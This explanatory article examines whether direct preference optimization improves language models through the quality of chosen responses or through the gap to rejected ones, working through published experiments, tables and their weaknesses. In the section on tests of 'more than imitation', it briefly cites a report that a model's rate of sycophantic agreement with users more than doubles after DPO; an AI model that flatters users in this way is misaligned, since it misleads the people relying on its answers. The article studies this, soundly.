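# Does preference training learn from good chosen responses or from the contrast with rejected ones?

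## What are chosen and rejected responses, and what does DPO do with them?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. Developers still use it; the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) both describe a DPO stage.

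Researchers disagree about which property of the pairs improves the model. The model may mostly copy the chosen responses, in which case better chosen responses should give a better model. Or it may learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, in which case a pair of mediocre responses might be enough, as long as one is clearly better than the other.

To see what DPO adds, it helps to start with plain imitation. A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. After pre-training on a large body of text, developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of good responses. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

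$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and 𝔼 for the average over the dataset. Lowering this loss means giving higher probability to the responses in the dataset, whatever their merits. Nothing in it tells the model what to avoid.

Preference pairs supply that missing half. Some come from people: the dialogue data in the original DPO experiments held 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a human's choice between them. Most popular datasets are now synthetic, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, with one language model rating what other models wrote. For LLM-jp-4, the developers sampled several responses per prompt from their own fine-tuned model, had a judge model score most of them from 1 to 10, and kept the highest scorer as chosen and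 the lowest as rejected. (A response sampled from the model in training is called on-policy.)

A cheaper method uses no judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took the chosen responses from one model and the rejected ones from a smaller model of the same family, assuming that the larger model usually writes better. "Chosen" therefore means only "preferred to the other one", and a chosen response can be poor.

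### The DPO loss and its gradient

Before DPO, the standard method first trained a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). This training used the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of preferring the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r is σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a chosen response that scores 2 higher gives about 0.88. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from the original model.

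That formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, which Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma. So the labels alone don't show whether both answers are excellent or both are bad.

DPO drops the separate reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities as scores. It needs two copies of the model. The policy, π_θ, is the one in training; the reference model, π_ref, is its frozen starting copy. The implicit reward of a response is

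$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

which is positive if the response has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less so. Putting this in place of the reward model's score gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

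Before the first training step, the two copies are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 15. The implicit rewards are then 0.5 and −1.5, a difference of 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 5 and that of the rejected one by 25, because the difference would still be 2. Researchers call such a fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

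Beta controls how far the policy may move. With β at 0.1, a lead of 2 requires the two log-probability changes to differ by 20; with β at 0.5, a difference of 4 is enough. A lower beta thus lets the policy travel further from the reference model before the loss flattens out. Values between 0.03 and 0.1 are common, according to Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

The gradient shows what a single training step does:

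$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}_{\text{raise chosen}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}_{\text{lower rejected}}\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front. The term for the chosen response then pushes its probability up, just as SFT would. The term for the rejected response, with its own minus sign, pushes that probability down. (These are pushes, not guaranteed outcomes: both responses depend on the same parameters, so lowering one can drag the other along.)

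The weight in front lies between 0 and 1. Lambert labels it "how wrong" in *Lecture 6* of his course. It is close to 1 when the policy's implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response, one half at the start of training, and close to 0 when the implicit reward is much higher for the chosen response. In the invented example it has dropped to 0.12. Training therefore shifts towards the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The remaining factor, β, scales the whole step.

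Without the weight and the rejected response, DPO reduces to SFT on the chosen responses, up to a constant. This makes the comparison between the two methods unusually clean, though not perfectly so, because DPO also uses a reference model.

Neither formula measures how good a response is. "How wrong" refers to the policy's ranking of the pair, so a pair with an excellent chosen response and a terrible rejected one starts with the same weight as a pair of nearly equal quality. Quality can affect training only through the words of the responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that ranking pairs correctly relative to the reference model does not establish an improvement in what the policy generates, so a low loss doesn't prove that the model now writes better. Experimenters have to test the outputs, often with LC-AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark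 in which a judge model compares a model's answers with a baseline's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

### Absolute quality and the gap

The absolute quality of a response is how good it is by itself. The gap is the quality of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one; some papers call it the delta or the margin. Measuring either one requires a number for quality, which studies get in three ways.

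One is a reward model's score. Pan and colleagues scored all their responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Such scores have no natural zero. Even the best responses to their prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, averaged −0.93, and the worst averaged −8.54. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) set the zero of their evaluation scores at the starting model's average, so a positive score means better than that average.

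Another is a grade from a judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade chosen responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Those from a small Qwen model averaged 3.98, while those in the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, averaged 4.44. Judges can also grade separate aspects of a response. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a judge to rate mathematical reasoning on five aspects, including factuality and whether each step follows from the last.

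The last way is to label responses as good or bad based on their generator's benchmark results. This takes little effort, but it doesn't grade individual responses. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the quality gap between two generators from the gap between the two responses in a pair, since two pairs from the same generators "can differ enormously". GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that Geng and colleagues assigned by model size.

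Whether chosen responses come from a weaker model also depends on the task. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the small Qwen model that generated the chosen responses and the Tülu model trained on them had nearly equal averages, 57.5 and 57.2. But the Qwen model scored much higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1 to 31.2), and the Tülu model scored much higher on DROP, a reading test (61.2 to 31.5).

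Length, formatting and similarity to the judge's own writing can all influence which response a judge or reward model prefers, according to earlier work reviewed by Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models can learn to favor length from their training data, where longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this bias in three of four models but not in Skywork. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following.

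So two studies can both report that they varied "quality" when they varied different things. Pan and colleagues found that their reward model and a judge model ranked responses differently on 10,000 prompts. They kept the reward model because training on the data it selected gave better results, which is a sensible practical reason but doesn't show that its scores are right.

### Four pairs

Even with a perfect measure, quality and gap are easy to confuse. Suppose a judge grades four made-up pairs from 1 to 5:

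| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Pairs A and B have equally good chosen responses but different gaps. Pairs A and C have the same gap, but A's chosen response is better. The quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap can therefore vary separately, and quality can vary even when the gap is zero. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) includes a test on pairs with tied scores, where both responses are good or both are bad.

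Improving the chosen response in pair C from 3 to 4, without changing the rejected one, gives the pair the same scores as pair B. This raises both the quality of the chosen response and the gap by one point, so if a model trained on such pairs does better, either change could be the reason.

In one comparison on UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues kept the worst response as the rejected one and replaced low-quality chosen responses with the best available. This raised the average score of the chosen responses from −4.90 to −0.93, which widened the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 3.64 to 7.61.

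Holding the gap constant avoids that problem, but then the rejected response has to change along with the chosen one. Going from pair C to pair A, for example, improves both responses and keeps the gap at 1. Because the gap is one score minus the other, no experiment can change just one of the three numbers. An experimenter can at best try several combinations and see which explanation fits the results.

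### Three tests of "more than imitation"

There are at least three versions of the claim that the contrast (raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one) teaches a model something beyond imitation. Each version needs its own test, because a model can pass one and fail another.

*DPO beats SFT on the same chosen responses.* Both methods get the same prompts and chosen responses, but only DPO gets the rejected ones. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. Such a result shows that DPO extracted something SFT did not, but not necessarily that the model learned a new skill from the rejected responses. DPO may also have done better because it keeps the policy near the reference model, because the SFT run was badly tuned, or because the starting model had little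 left to learn from the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues raise this last possibility about their own comparison, since their starting model had already been through SFT on stronger data.

*The trained model surpasses the quality of the chosen responses.* This is a harder test, because a model trained with DPO could easily beat one trained with SFT and still write worse responses than the chosen ones. The test must also require improvement over the starting model, since a model that was already better than its chosen responses would pass without learning anything. Geng and colleagues include both conditions in their hypothesis: the chosen response is no better than what the model can already do, and training still lifts the model above that level. The result also depends on the measure, because a judge may rate a model above its chosen responses for writing at greater length, even if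 its accuracy hasn't improved.

*The model acquires behaviour that the chosen responses do not display.* This behaviour need not be an improvement. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two, and it went from about 6 headings per response to 81, far more than any chosen response contained. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports what may be a more harmful example, in which the rate at which Olmo 3 sycophantically agrees with users more than doubles after its DPO stage. But sycophancy is much harder to check for than headings, and the chosen responses may have contained it in a form that nobody thought to look for.

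## Do DPO's gains follow the quality of the chosen response more than the gap?

Pan and colleagues tried enough combinations of chosen and rejected responses to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap, at least for one model. They concluded that DPO's gains depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response, and their results support this over the range of gaps they tested. Their theorems about the DPO optimum and their comparison with SFT also support this conclusion. But other experiments show that DPO barely improves the model when the two responses are almost equally good, however good the chosen response is.

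Pan and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its SFT stage but before preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of human-written conversations. For each prompt, they gathered five responses, some already in the datasets and some from Mistral models. They ranked the five by the reward model's score and called them best, high, medium, low and worst. Pairing the responses from any two ranks gives a preference dataset. Every run used a beta of 0.1 and two passes over the data, and nearly all the results are averages over three random seeds.

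### Changing one response at a time

The starting model scored 12.7 on LC-AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs at least doubled that score, whichever ranks Pan and colleagues combined. The chosen scores and gaps below are averages in reward-model points:

| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen score | Gap | LC-AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 |
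| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 |

In the first four rows, the rejected response is always the worst one, and the chosen response improves from low to best. The benchmark score rises from 25.8 to 36.5, but the gap widens by exactly as much as the chosen response's score improves, so these rows alone can't show whether the gain comes from the better chosen response or the wider gap.

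The last four rows keep the best response as the chosen one and vary the rejected one. The gap more than triples, from 2.29 to 7.61, but the benchmark score rises only from 33.6 to 36.5. Pan and colleagues say that performance shows no monotonic trend as the rejected response changes. That is fair for Open Assistant 2, where the scores stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 in no particular order. But it understates the effect on UltraFeedback, where LC-AlpacaEval 2, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions) all rose slightly every time the rejected response got worse.

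Comparing rows across the two series is more informative than looking at either series alone. The best–high dataset has a gap of 2.29 and a benchmark score of 33.6, while the high–worst dataset has a gap more than twice as wide, 5.32, but a score of only 30.9. If the gap drove the gains, high–worst should have scored higher. The best–low and low–worst datasets have nearly the same gap (3.97 and 3.64), but best–low, which has better chosen responses, scored 34.5, compared with 25.8 for low–worst.

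The same pattern appears on Open Assistant 2, at a smaller scale. Best–high pairs beat high–worst pairs by 19.6 to 17.4, despite a smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses (1.80 versus 3.23). Training on these prompts also lowered IFEval below the starting model's 74.3 in every run, with the lowest score, 66.5, coming from low-quality chosen responses. Training on correctly ordered pairs can therefore still make a model worse at some tasks.

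The table's result for low–worst pairs fits less neatly with the emphasis on quality. These pairs use the second-worst of five responses as the chosen one, yet training on them raised the model's score from 12.7 to 25.8. That 13.1-point gain is larger than the further 10.7 points gained by using the best responses as the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues similarly found that pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model. But "low" is only a rank among five responses, and those responses may still have been better than what the starting model wrote.

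### Holding the gap constant

Pan and colleagues then built datasets specifically to separate quality from the gap, using UltraFeedback's original responses. Four of them combine higher or lower chosen quality with a wide or narrow gap. Two more keep the chosen responses of an existing dataset and swap in rejected responses from another one. In the table, each swapped dataset stands directly below the dataset whose chosen responses it shares:

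| Dataset | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | LC-AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, wide gap | −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Same chosen, better rejected | −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, narrow gap | −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Same chosen, worse rejected | −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, wide gap | −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, narrow gap | −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

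Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap was about 3.5 (33.0 against 24.3) and 7.1 points when it was about 1.4 (28.4 against 21.3). Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 1.4 points in one comparison (33.0 against 31.6) and 0.8 in another (29.2 against 28.4).

These changes weren't all the same size, so it is fairer to divide each gain by the change in reward-model score behind it:

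- Chosen quality, wide gap: 8.7 points for a change of 2.17, or 4.0 per reward-model point.
- Chosen quality, narrow gap: 7.1 for a change of 3.03, or 2.3 per point.
- Gap, first swap: 1.4 for a change of 1.62, or 0.9 per point.
- Gap, second swap: 0.8 for a change of 3.17, or 0.25 per point.

On these figures, a one-point increase in chosen quality adds between three and sixteen times as much to DPO's gains as a one-point increase in the gap. The range is wide because it rests on four differences between six datasets, but chosen quality has the larger effect in every comparison.

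Raising the quality of the chosen responses at a constant gap also raises the quality of the rejected ones, so the better rejected responses could be the real cause of the gains. The swaps make this unlikely, because when the chosen responses were identical, training on the dataset with the better rejected responses gave slightly lower scores both times.

Pan and colleagues also report a larger effect for the gap, of 3.0 to 4.6 points, from comparing the wide-gap and narrow-gap datasets directly. But the wide-gap datasets also have better chosen responses, although the paper labels chosen quality as constant in this comparison. For the high-quality datasets, the average chosen score is −2.98 with the wide gap and −3.56 with the narrow gap. For the low-quality datasets, the scores are −5.15 and −6.59, respectively.

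Among the high-quality datasets, replacing only the chosen responses in the narrow-gap dataset raises the score from 28.4 to 31.6, and replacing the rejected responses as well raises it to 33.0. So 3.2 of the 4.6 points came with the new chosen responses and 1.4 with the new rejected ones. There is no such swap for the low-quality datasets, but their chosen responses differ by 1.44 reward-model points, which at 2.3 benchmark points each would account for the whole difference of 3.0. The mislabelled comparison therefore overstates the effect of the gap, and correcting it strengthens Pan and colleagues' conclusion.

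Those 3.2 points came from chosen responses that scored only 0.58 points higher on the reward model. That is 5.5 points per reward-model point, well above the other estimates. Either this is noise or the two sets of chosen responses differ in some way that the average reward-model score doesn't capture.

The small effects could be noise. LC-AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and for a model that wins 30% of them, the sampling error is roughly 1.6 points. Averaging over three seeds reduces the randomness from training, but not from the choice of benchmark questions. The error in a comparison between two models is smaller than this suggests if they tend to win on the same questions. Effects of 7.1 and 8.7 points are too large to be explained by this error, but an effect of 0.8 could easily be zero, and one of 1.4 is only slightly more certain. Still, worse rejected responses helped in both swaps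 and at every step of the UltraFeedback series, so a small benefit from a wider gap is more likely than none.

The size of the result depends heavily on LC-AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by a judge model. A reward model selected the training data, and if it scores responses much as the judge does, better "quality" will partly mean a closer match to the judge's preferences. Scores on the other benchmarks, which have fixed scoring rules, moved much less but in the same direction, and agreement between the two models can't explain that. At a constant gap, better chosen responses raised MMLU by 1.4 to 3.0 points, IFEval by 1.9 to 3.1, and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K by 0.7 to 2.8. Swapping the rejected responses changed none of the three by more than 0.9.

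The meaning of "quality" in these experiments is less clear. The five responses to each prompt came from several models, so the higher ranks may simply contain more responses from stronger models, with their particular style and format. The results also come from only one starting model, at one size and one value of beta.

### Mixing in the model's own responses

Besides quality and the gap, Pan and colleagues tested whether the source of the responses matters. They rebuilt 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs using on-policy responses to address exposure bias, the mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it produces itself. For each selected prompt, they sampled eight responses from the starting model, took the one with the highest reward-model score, and paired it with the existing chosen response.

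With the best chosen responses, this raised the LC-AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and to 39.2 at 20%. The GSM8K score also rose, from 80.8 to about 82, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by about two points. With medium-quality chosen responses, the LC-AlpacaEval 2 scores were only 27.7 and 27.4.

Pan and colleagues compare those last two scores with a baseline of 25.8, which makes the gain at most 1.9 points. That baseline appears to be a mistake, because all five of its benchmark scores match the run with low-quality chosen responses. Compared with the run with medium-quality chosen responses, which scored 26.7 and appears to be the right baseline, the gain is at most 1.0 point.

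They conclude that on-policy responses amplify good data but can't make up for weak chosen responses. The numbers fit this conclusion, but the 4.9-point gain complicates their main result. It came from changing just one pair in ten, yet it is larger than the 2.9 points they got from varying the rejected response's quality over its whole range. Perhaps whether the model would have written the rejected response matters much more than how bad that response is.

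The experiment can't settle this, because the chosen responses may not have stayed the same. Pan and colleagues write that they generated on-policy rejected responses and shared the chosen ones across the mixtures. But in their published algorithm, a sampled response that outscores the existing chosen response becomes the new chosen response, and the old one becomes the rejected one. Some of the gain may therefore come from better chosen responses.

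### How bad should the rejected response be?

Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that better chosen responses improve performance "regardless of the quality of the rejected responses", which is a stronger claim than their experiments can support. They cite *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) as earlier support for the view that rejected responses play a minor role.

That experiment sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model and always used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. The rejected response was either the lowest-scoring one or a random pick from the other 15. The two options showed no clear difference on AlpacaEval, the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2. With one set of prompts, training with the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one gave a win rate of 72.5%, compared with 70.0% for a random pick. With another set, the win rates were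 69.2% and 69.9%. The standard errors were about 2.6 points.

Pan and colleagues describe these results as similar performance, but the results differed more on MT-Bench, a second benchmark in which a judge grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Across the two sets of prompts, training with the worst response as the rejected one led to grades of 5.34 and 5.24. Using a random response instead led to 5.07 and 5.04, both below the starting model's 5.12. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random pick is sometimes a good response, which makes the training signal noisy. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of 0.2 or 0.3 are weak evidence, though they point the same way for both sets of prompts.

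Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a much finer test in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. They kept seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and the ones closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and they trained a separate model on each kind of pair. Repeating this for four starting models gave 84 trained models, which they compared on LC-AlpacaEval 2.

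Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.8 before training. When the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one, the model's score after training depended on the rejected response. It was 25.9 when the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, and so nearly as good as the chosen one. It rose to 38.1 when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, and to 47.7 when it was average. Rejected responses one and two standard deviations below the mean made little further difference (47.8 and 48.1), and using the very worst response reduced the score to 43.1.

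The score varied by 22 points across the six cases even though the chosen responses were identical, so DPO can't have been only imitating them. Pan and colleagues' "regardless" is therefore too strong. But in the same grid, the score barely changes as the rejected response goes from average to two standard deviations below average. An experiment within that range would find that the gap hardly matters, which may be why they found so little effect.

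The grid also allows the comparison at equal gaps, with gaps measured in standard deviations (SD) of the reward score:

| Starting model | Average chosen, gap 2 SD | Chosen at +2 SD, gap 1 SD | Chosen at +2 SD, gap 2 SD | Chosen at +2 SD, gap 4 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, own SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.8 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B, own SFT | 12.5 | 11.2 | 16.7 | 18.1 |
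| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 21.9 | 26.8 | 32.6 |

At a gap of two standard deviations, better chosen responses improved all four models by 1.9 to 9.0 points. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' result, which came from different models and a different reward model. With the chosen response fixed at two standard deviations above the mean, widening the gap from one standard deviation to two added 2.7 to 13.2 points. Widening it further to four added less than 1.5 points for three of the models.

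Mistral-7B-Instruct was the only model for which the gap mattered more. It gained 5.9 points from that last widening and only 1.9 from better chosen responses at an equal gap. It was also the only model that Xiao and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.1 rather than 0.01. Beta alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues also used 0.1 and found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more.

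Pan and colleagues' narrowest average gap was 1.34 reward-model points, and widening it to 4.51 added just 0.8 to the benchmark score. These gaps are hard to place on this curve because the two studies' reward models use different scales, so the published averages don't show whether 1.34 is "narrow" in Xiao and colleagues' sense. Pan and colleagues' responses also came from several models and probably differed in more ways than 200 samples from a single model do, which might make a small difference in quality easier to learn from.

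The drop at the very bottom matters in practice because developers often pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. With this pairing, drawing more samples eventually made Llama-3-8B-Instruct worse, even though the best of 400 responses should beat the best of 5 and the gap also grows. The score rose from 45.2 with 5 samples to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. When Xiao and colleagues kept the best of the 400 as the chosen response but used a less extreme rejected response, two standard deviations below the mean, the score was 49.1.

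Their explanation is overfitting to outliers. The distance between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. They put this distance into the sigmoid function of the DPO loss and conclude that the training signal fades as the distance grows. This argument doesn't work as it stands, because the DPO loss contains implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so the signal can fade only once the policy itself has learned to separate the two responses. That may well happen faster for extreme pairs, and the training loss did fall lowest on the highest–lowest pairs. But we can still only guess why learning to reject the worst response should do less good than learning to reject a merely bad one.

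Xiao and colleagues' remedy is simple. They take the worst of 5 samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. As the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, performance then improved for all four models, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (Like Pan and colleagues' first series, this can't tell quality from the gap.)

A reward gap also doesn't show how two responses differ. Two pairs may have the same gap even though one differs only in a single important error and the other also differs in length, tone and layout. *DCRM* (2025) introduces a measure that favours pairs with large desired differences and few noisy ones. Datasets that scored higher on this measure generally produced better models, and selecting pairs by it improved results on three chat benchmarks. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response's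 quality, but it may help explain why the size of the gap predicts so little once the gap is reasonably wide.

### Prompts limit how good the chosen response can be

All these experiments keep the prompts fixed and look for better responses to them. But an ambiguous or incomplete prompt may have no good response. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) measured this in *Instruction Quality Matters*. They sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts into three groups by scores for clarity, completeness and five other criteria, then had Llama-3-8B write 16 responses to each prompt.

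On the reward model's scale, the best of the 16 responses averaged 0.150 for high-quality prompts and 0.128 for low-quality ones, while the worst averaged 0.092 and 0.063. High-quality prompts raised the worst score slightly more than the best, so the gap between them was smaller, at 0.058 rather than 0.065. If DPO's gains depended mainly on this gap, developers should prefer the low-quality prompts.

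To test the effect on training, Lee and colleagues repaired weak prompts instead of discarding them. The model being trained wrote two responses to each of 32,000 prompts. If the lower-scoring response fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote the prompt, and the model responded again, for up to three rounds. On LC-AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B scored 11.9 after DPO on the original data and 18.8 after DPO on the repaired data. Mistral-7B scored 13.0 and 14.6. Simply paraphrasing the prompts lowered Llama-3-8B's score to 9.8, and filtering the original data by reward lowered it to 9.0. Human evaluators judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task.

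This is consistent with the view that chosen quality limits what DPO can achieve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chosen quality, because rewriting a prompt changes both responses and the gap between them. The model may also benefit simply from training on clearer tasks. The large gain for Llama-3-8B also depended on the reward model. When a second reward model assigned the preference labels, the score rose only from 11.7 to 13.9. When another replaced ArmoRM, DPO on the original prompts already reached 16.6, and repairing the prompts added only 0.6.

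## What does removing pairs with weak chosen responses achieve?

If DPO's gains depend mainly on the chosen responses, a developer who can't get better ones could still benefit from removing the pairs with the worst chosen responses. Filtered DPO, which Morimura and colleagues based on this idea, beat ordinary DPO in their tests on small models. That fits Pan and colleagues' later finding about chosen quality, but the filter also changes several other things, which weakens the evidence. In a direct comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, filtering by the rejected response or by the gap between the two responses worked better than filtering by the chosen response.

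### How filtered DPO works

The preparation is standard: SFT, then training a reward model on the preference pairs. DPO then runs in epochs, which are complete passes over the data. Before each epoch, the method checks every pair still in the dataset:

1. The current policy writes one response to the prompt.
2. The reward model scores that response and the pair's chosen response.
3. If the policy's response scores higher, the method drops the pair for good.

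The policy trains on the remaining pairs for one epoch, and then the check starts again. The check does not use the rejected response, and the policy's own responses never become training data.

Suppose the chosen response to some prompt scores 0.8. Before the first epoch, the policy's response scores 0.3, so the method keeps the pair for training. By the second epoch, the policy has improved, and its new response to the same prompt scores 1.1. The method now drops the pair because the chosen response still scores only 0.8. A pair whose chosen response scores 1.9 would pass both checks.

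Each check relies on a single sampled response, so one unusually good sample can remove a pair permanently, while a poor one only leaves the pair to be checked again. If a chosen response beats 80% of the policy's responses, its pair has about an 11% chance of surviving ten checks, even if the policy never improves. Consistent with this, Morimura and colleagues found that the number of remaining pairs decayed exponentially.

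### Tests on small models

Their models came from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and had 160 million, 1.4 billion or 2.8 billion parameters. A separate reward model trained on human preferences, which they call the gold reward model, labelled the training pairs and graded the trained models in place of human raters.

For the two smaller models, they used 20,000 training prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and built three versions of the preference data. In the low-quality version, the starting model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response. In the high-quality version, it wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected one. The mixed version took half its pairs from each.

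With a perfect reward model, a fresh response from the starting model would beat the better of two earlier ones a third of the time and the best of 16 one time in 17. The filter's first check would therefore remove about 33% of the low-quality pairs in the mixed data but only 6% of the high-quality ones.

Morimura and colleagues first compared DPO with the older method of reinforcement learning against a reward model, using PPO. Over five runs with the 160M model, DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while the PPO-based method did about equally well on both. This makes sense because the PPO-based method trains the policy on its own responses and uses those in the dataset only to train the reward model.

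With the 1.4B model, filtered DPO on the mixed data performed about as well as ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. Filtering even improved the 160M model's results on the low-quality data alone by 4.1%, though the standard error of 1.9 makes that result uncertain.

A more realistic test used the 2.8B model and two sets of conversations from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. To imitate a developer who can afford only a few good human-supplied responses, Morimura and colleagues kept the original responses in a quarter of the data and used responses from their own SFT model in the rest. They then repeated the test with half and half. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's:

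| Data | Original responses | Gold reward, DPO → filtered DPO | Win rate, DPO → filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 1.42 → 1.94 | 0.543 → 0.628 |
| Helpful | 50% | 1.72 → 1.85 | 0.575 → 0.602 |
| Harmless | 25% | 2.66 → 3.20 | 0.891 → 0.944 |
| Harmless | 50% | 2.74 → 3.23 | 0.856 → 0.955 |

On the helpful data, the gain in gold reward shrinks from 0.52 to 0.13 when more of the responses are originals. This is consistent with weak chosen responses holding DPO back, since there were fewer of them to remove. But on the harmless data, the gain hardly shrinks. Two human annotators compared responses to 50 test prompts from each dataset and preferred filtered DPO in 66% of their helpfulness judgments and 60% of their harmlessness judgments. The sample is small, but it suggests that the method wasn't just exploiting the gold reward model.

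Morimura and colleagues also varied the filter, using the 160M model. Smaller reward models worked better than larger ones, which they don't explain. Making the policy's responses less random didn't help and sometimes hurt, though it should have made the checks more reliable. They also tried dropping a pair only if the policy's response beat the chosen one by a minimum margin. This made the removals more accurate but left more weak pairs in the data. Larger margins generally gave worse models, so for these models, keeping a weak pair seems to have done more harm than losing a good one.

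### Why would a weak chosen response do so much harm?

A preference dataset can mislead DPO by labelling a good response as rejected or a bad one as chosen. Morimura and colleagues argue that the second does more damage. If training makes one good response less likely, the model can still produce many others. But if training makes a bad response more likely, that probability has to come from somewhere, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, and so the better responses lose part of their share. (They add a calculation suggesting that DPO changes the chosen response's probability by more than the rejected one's.)

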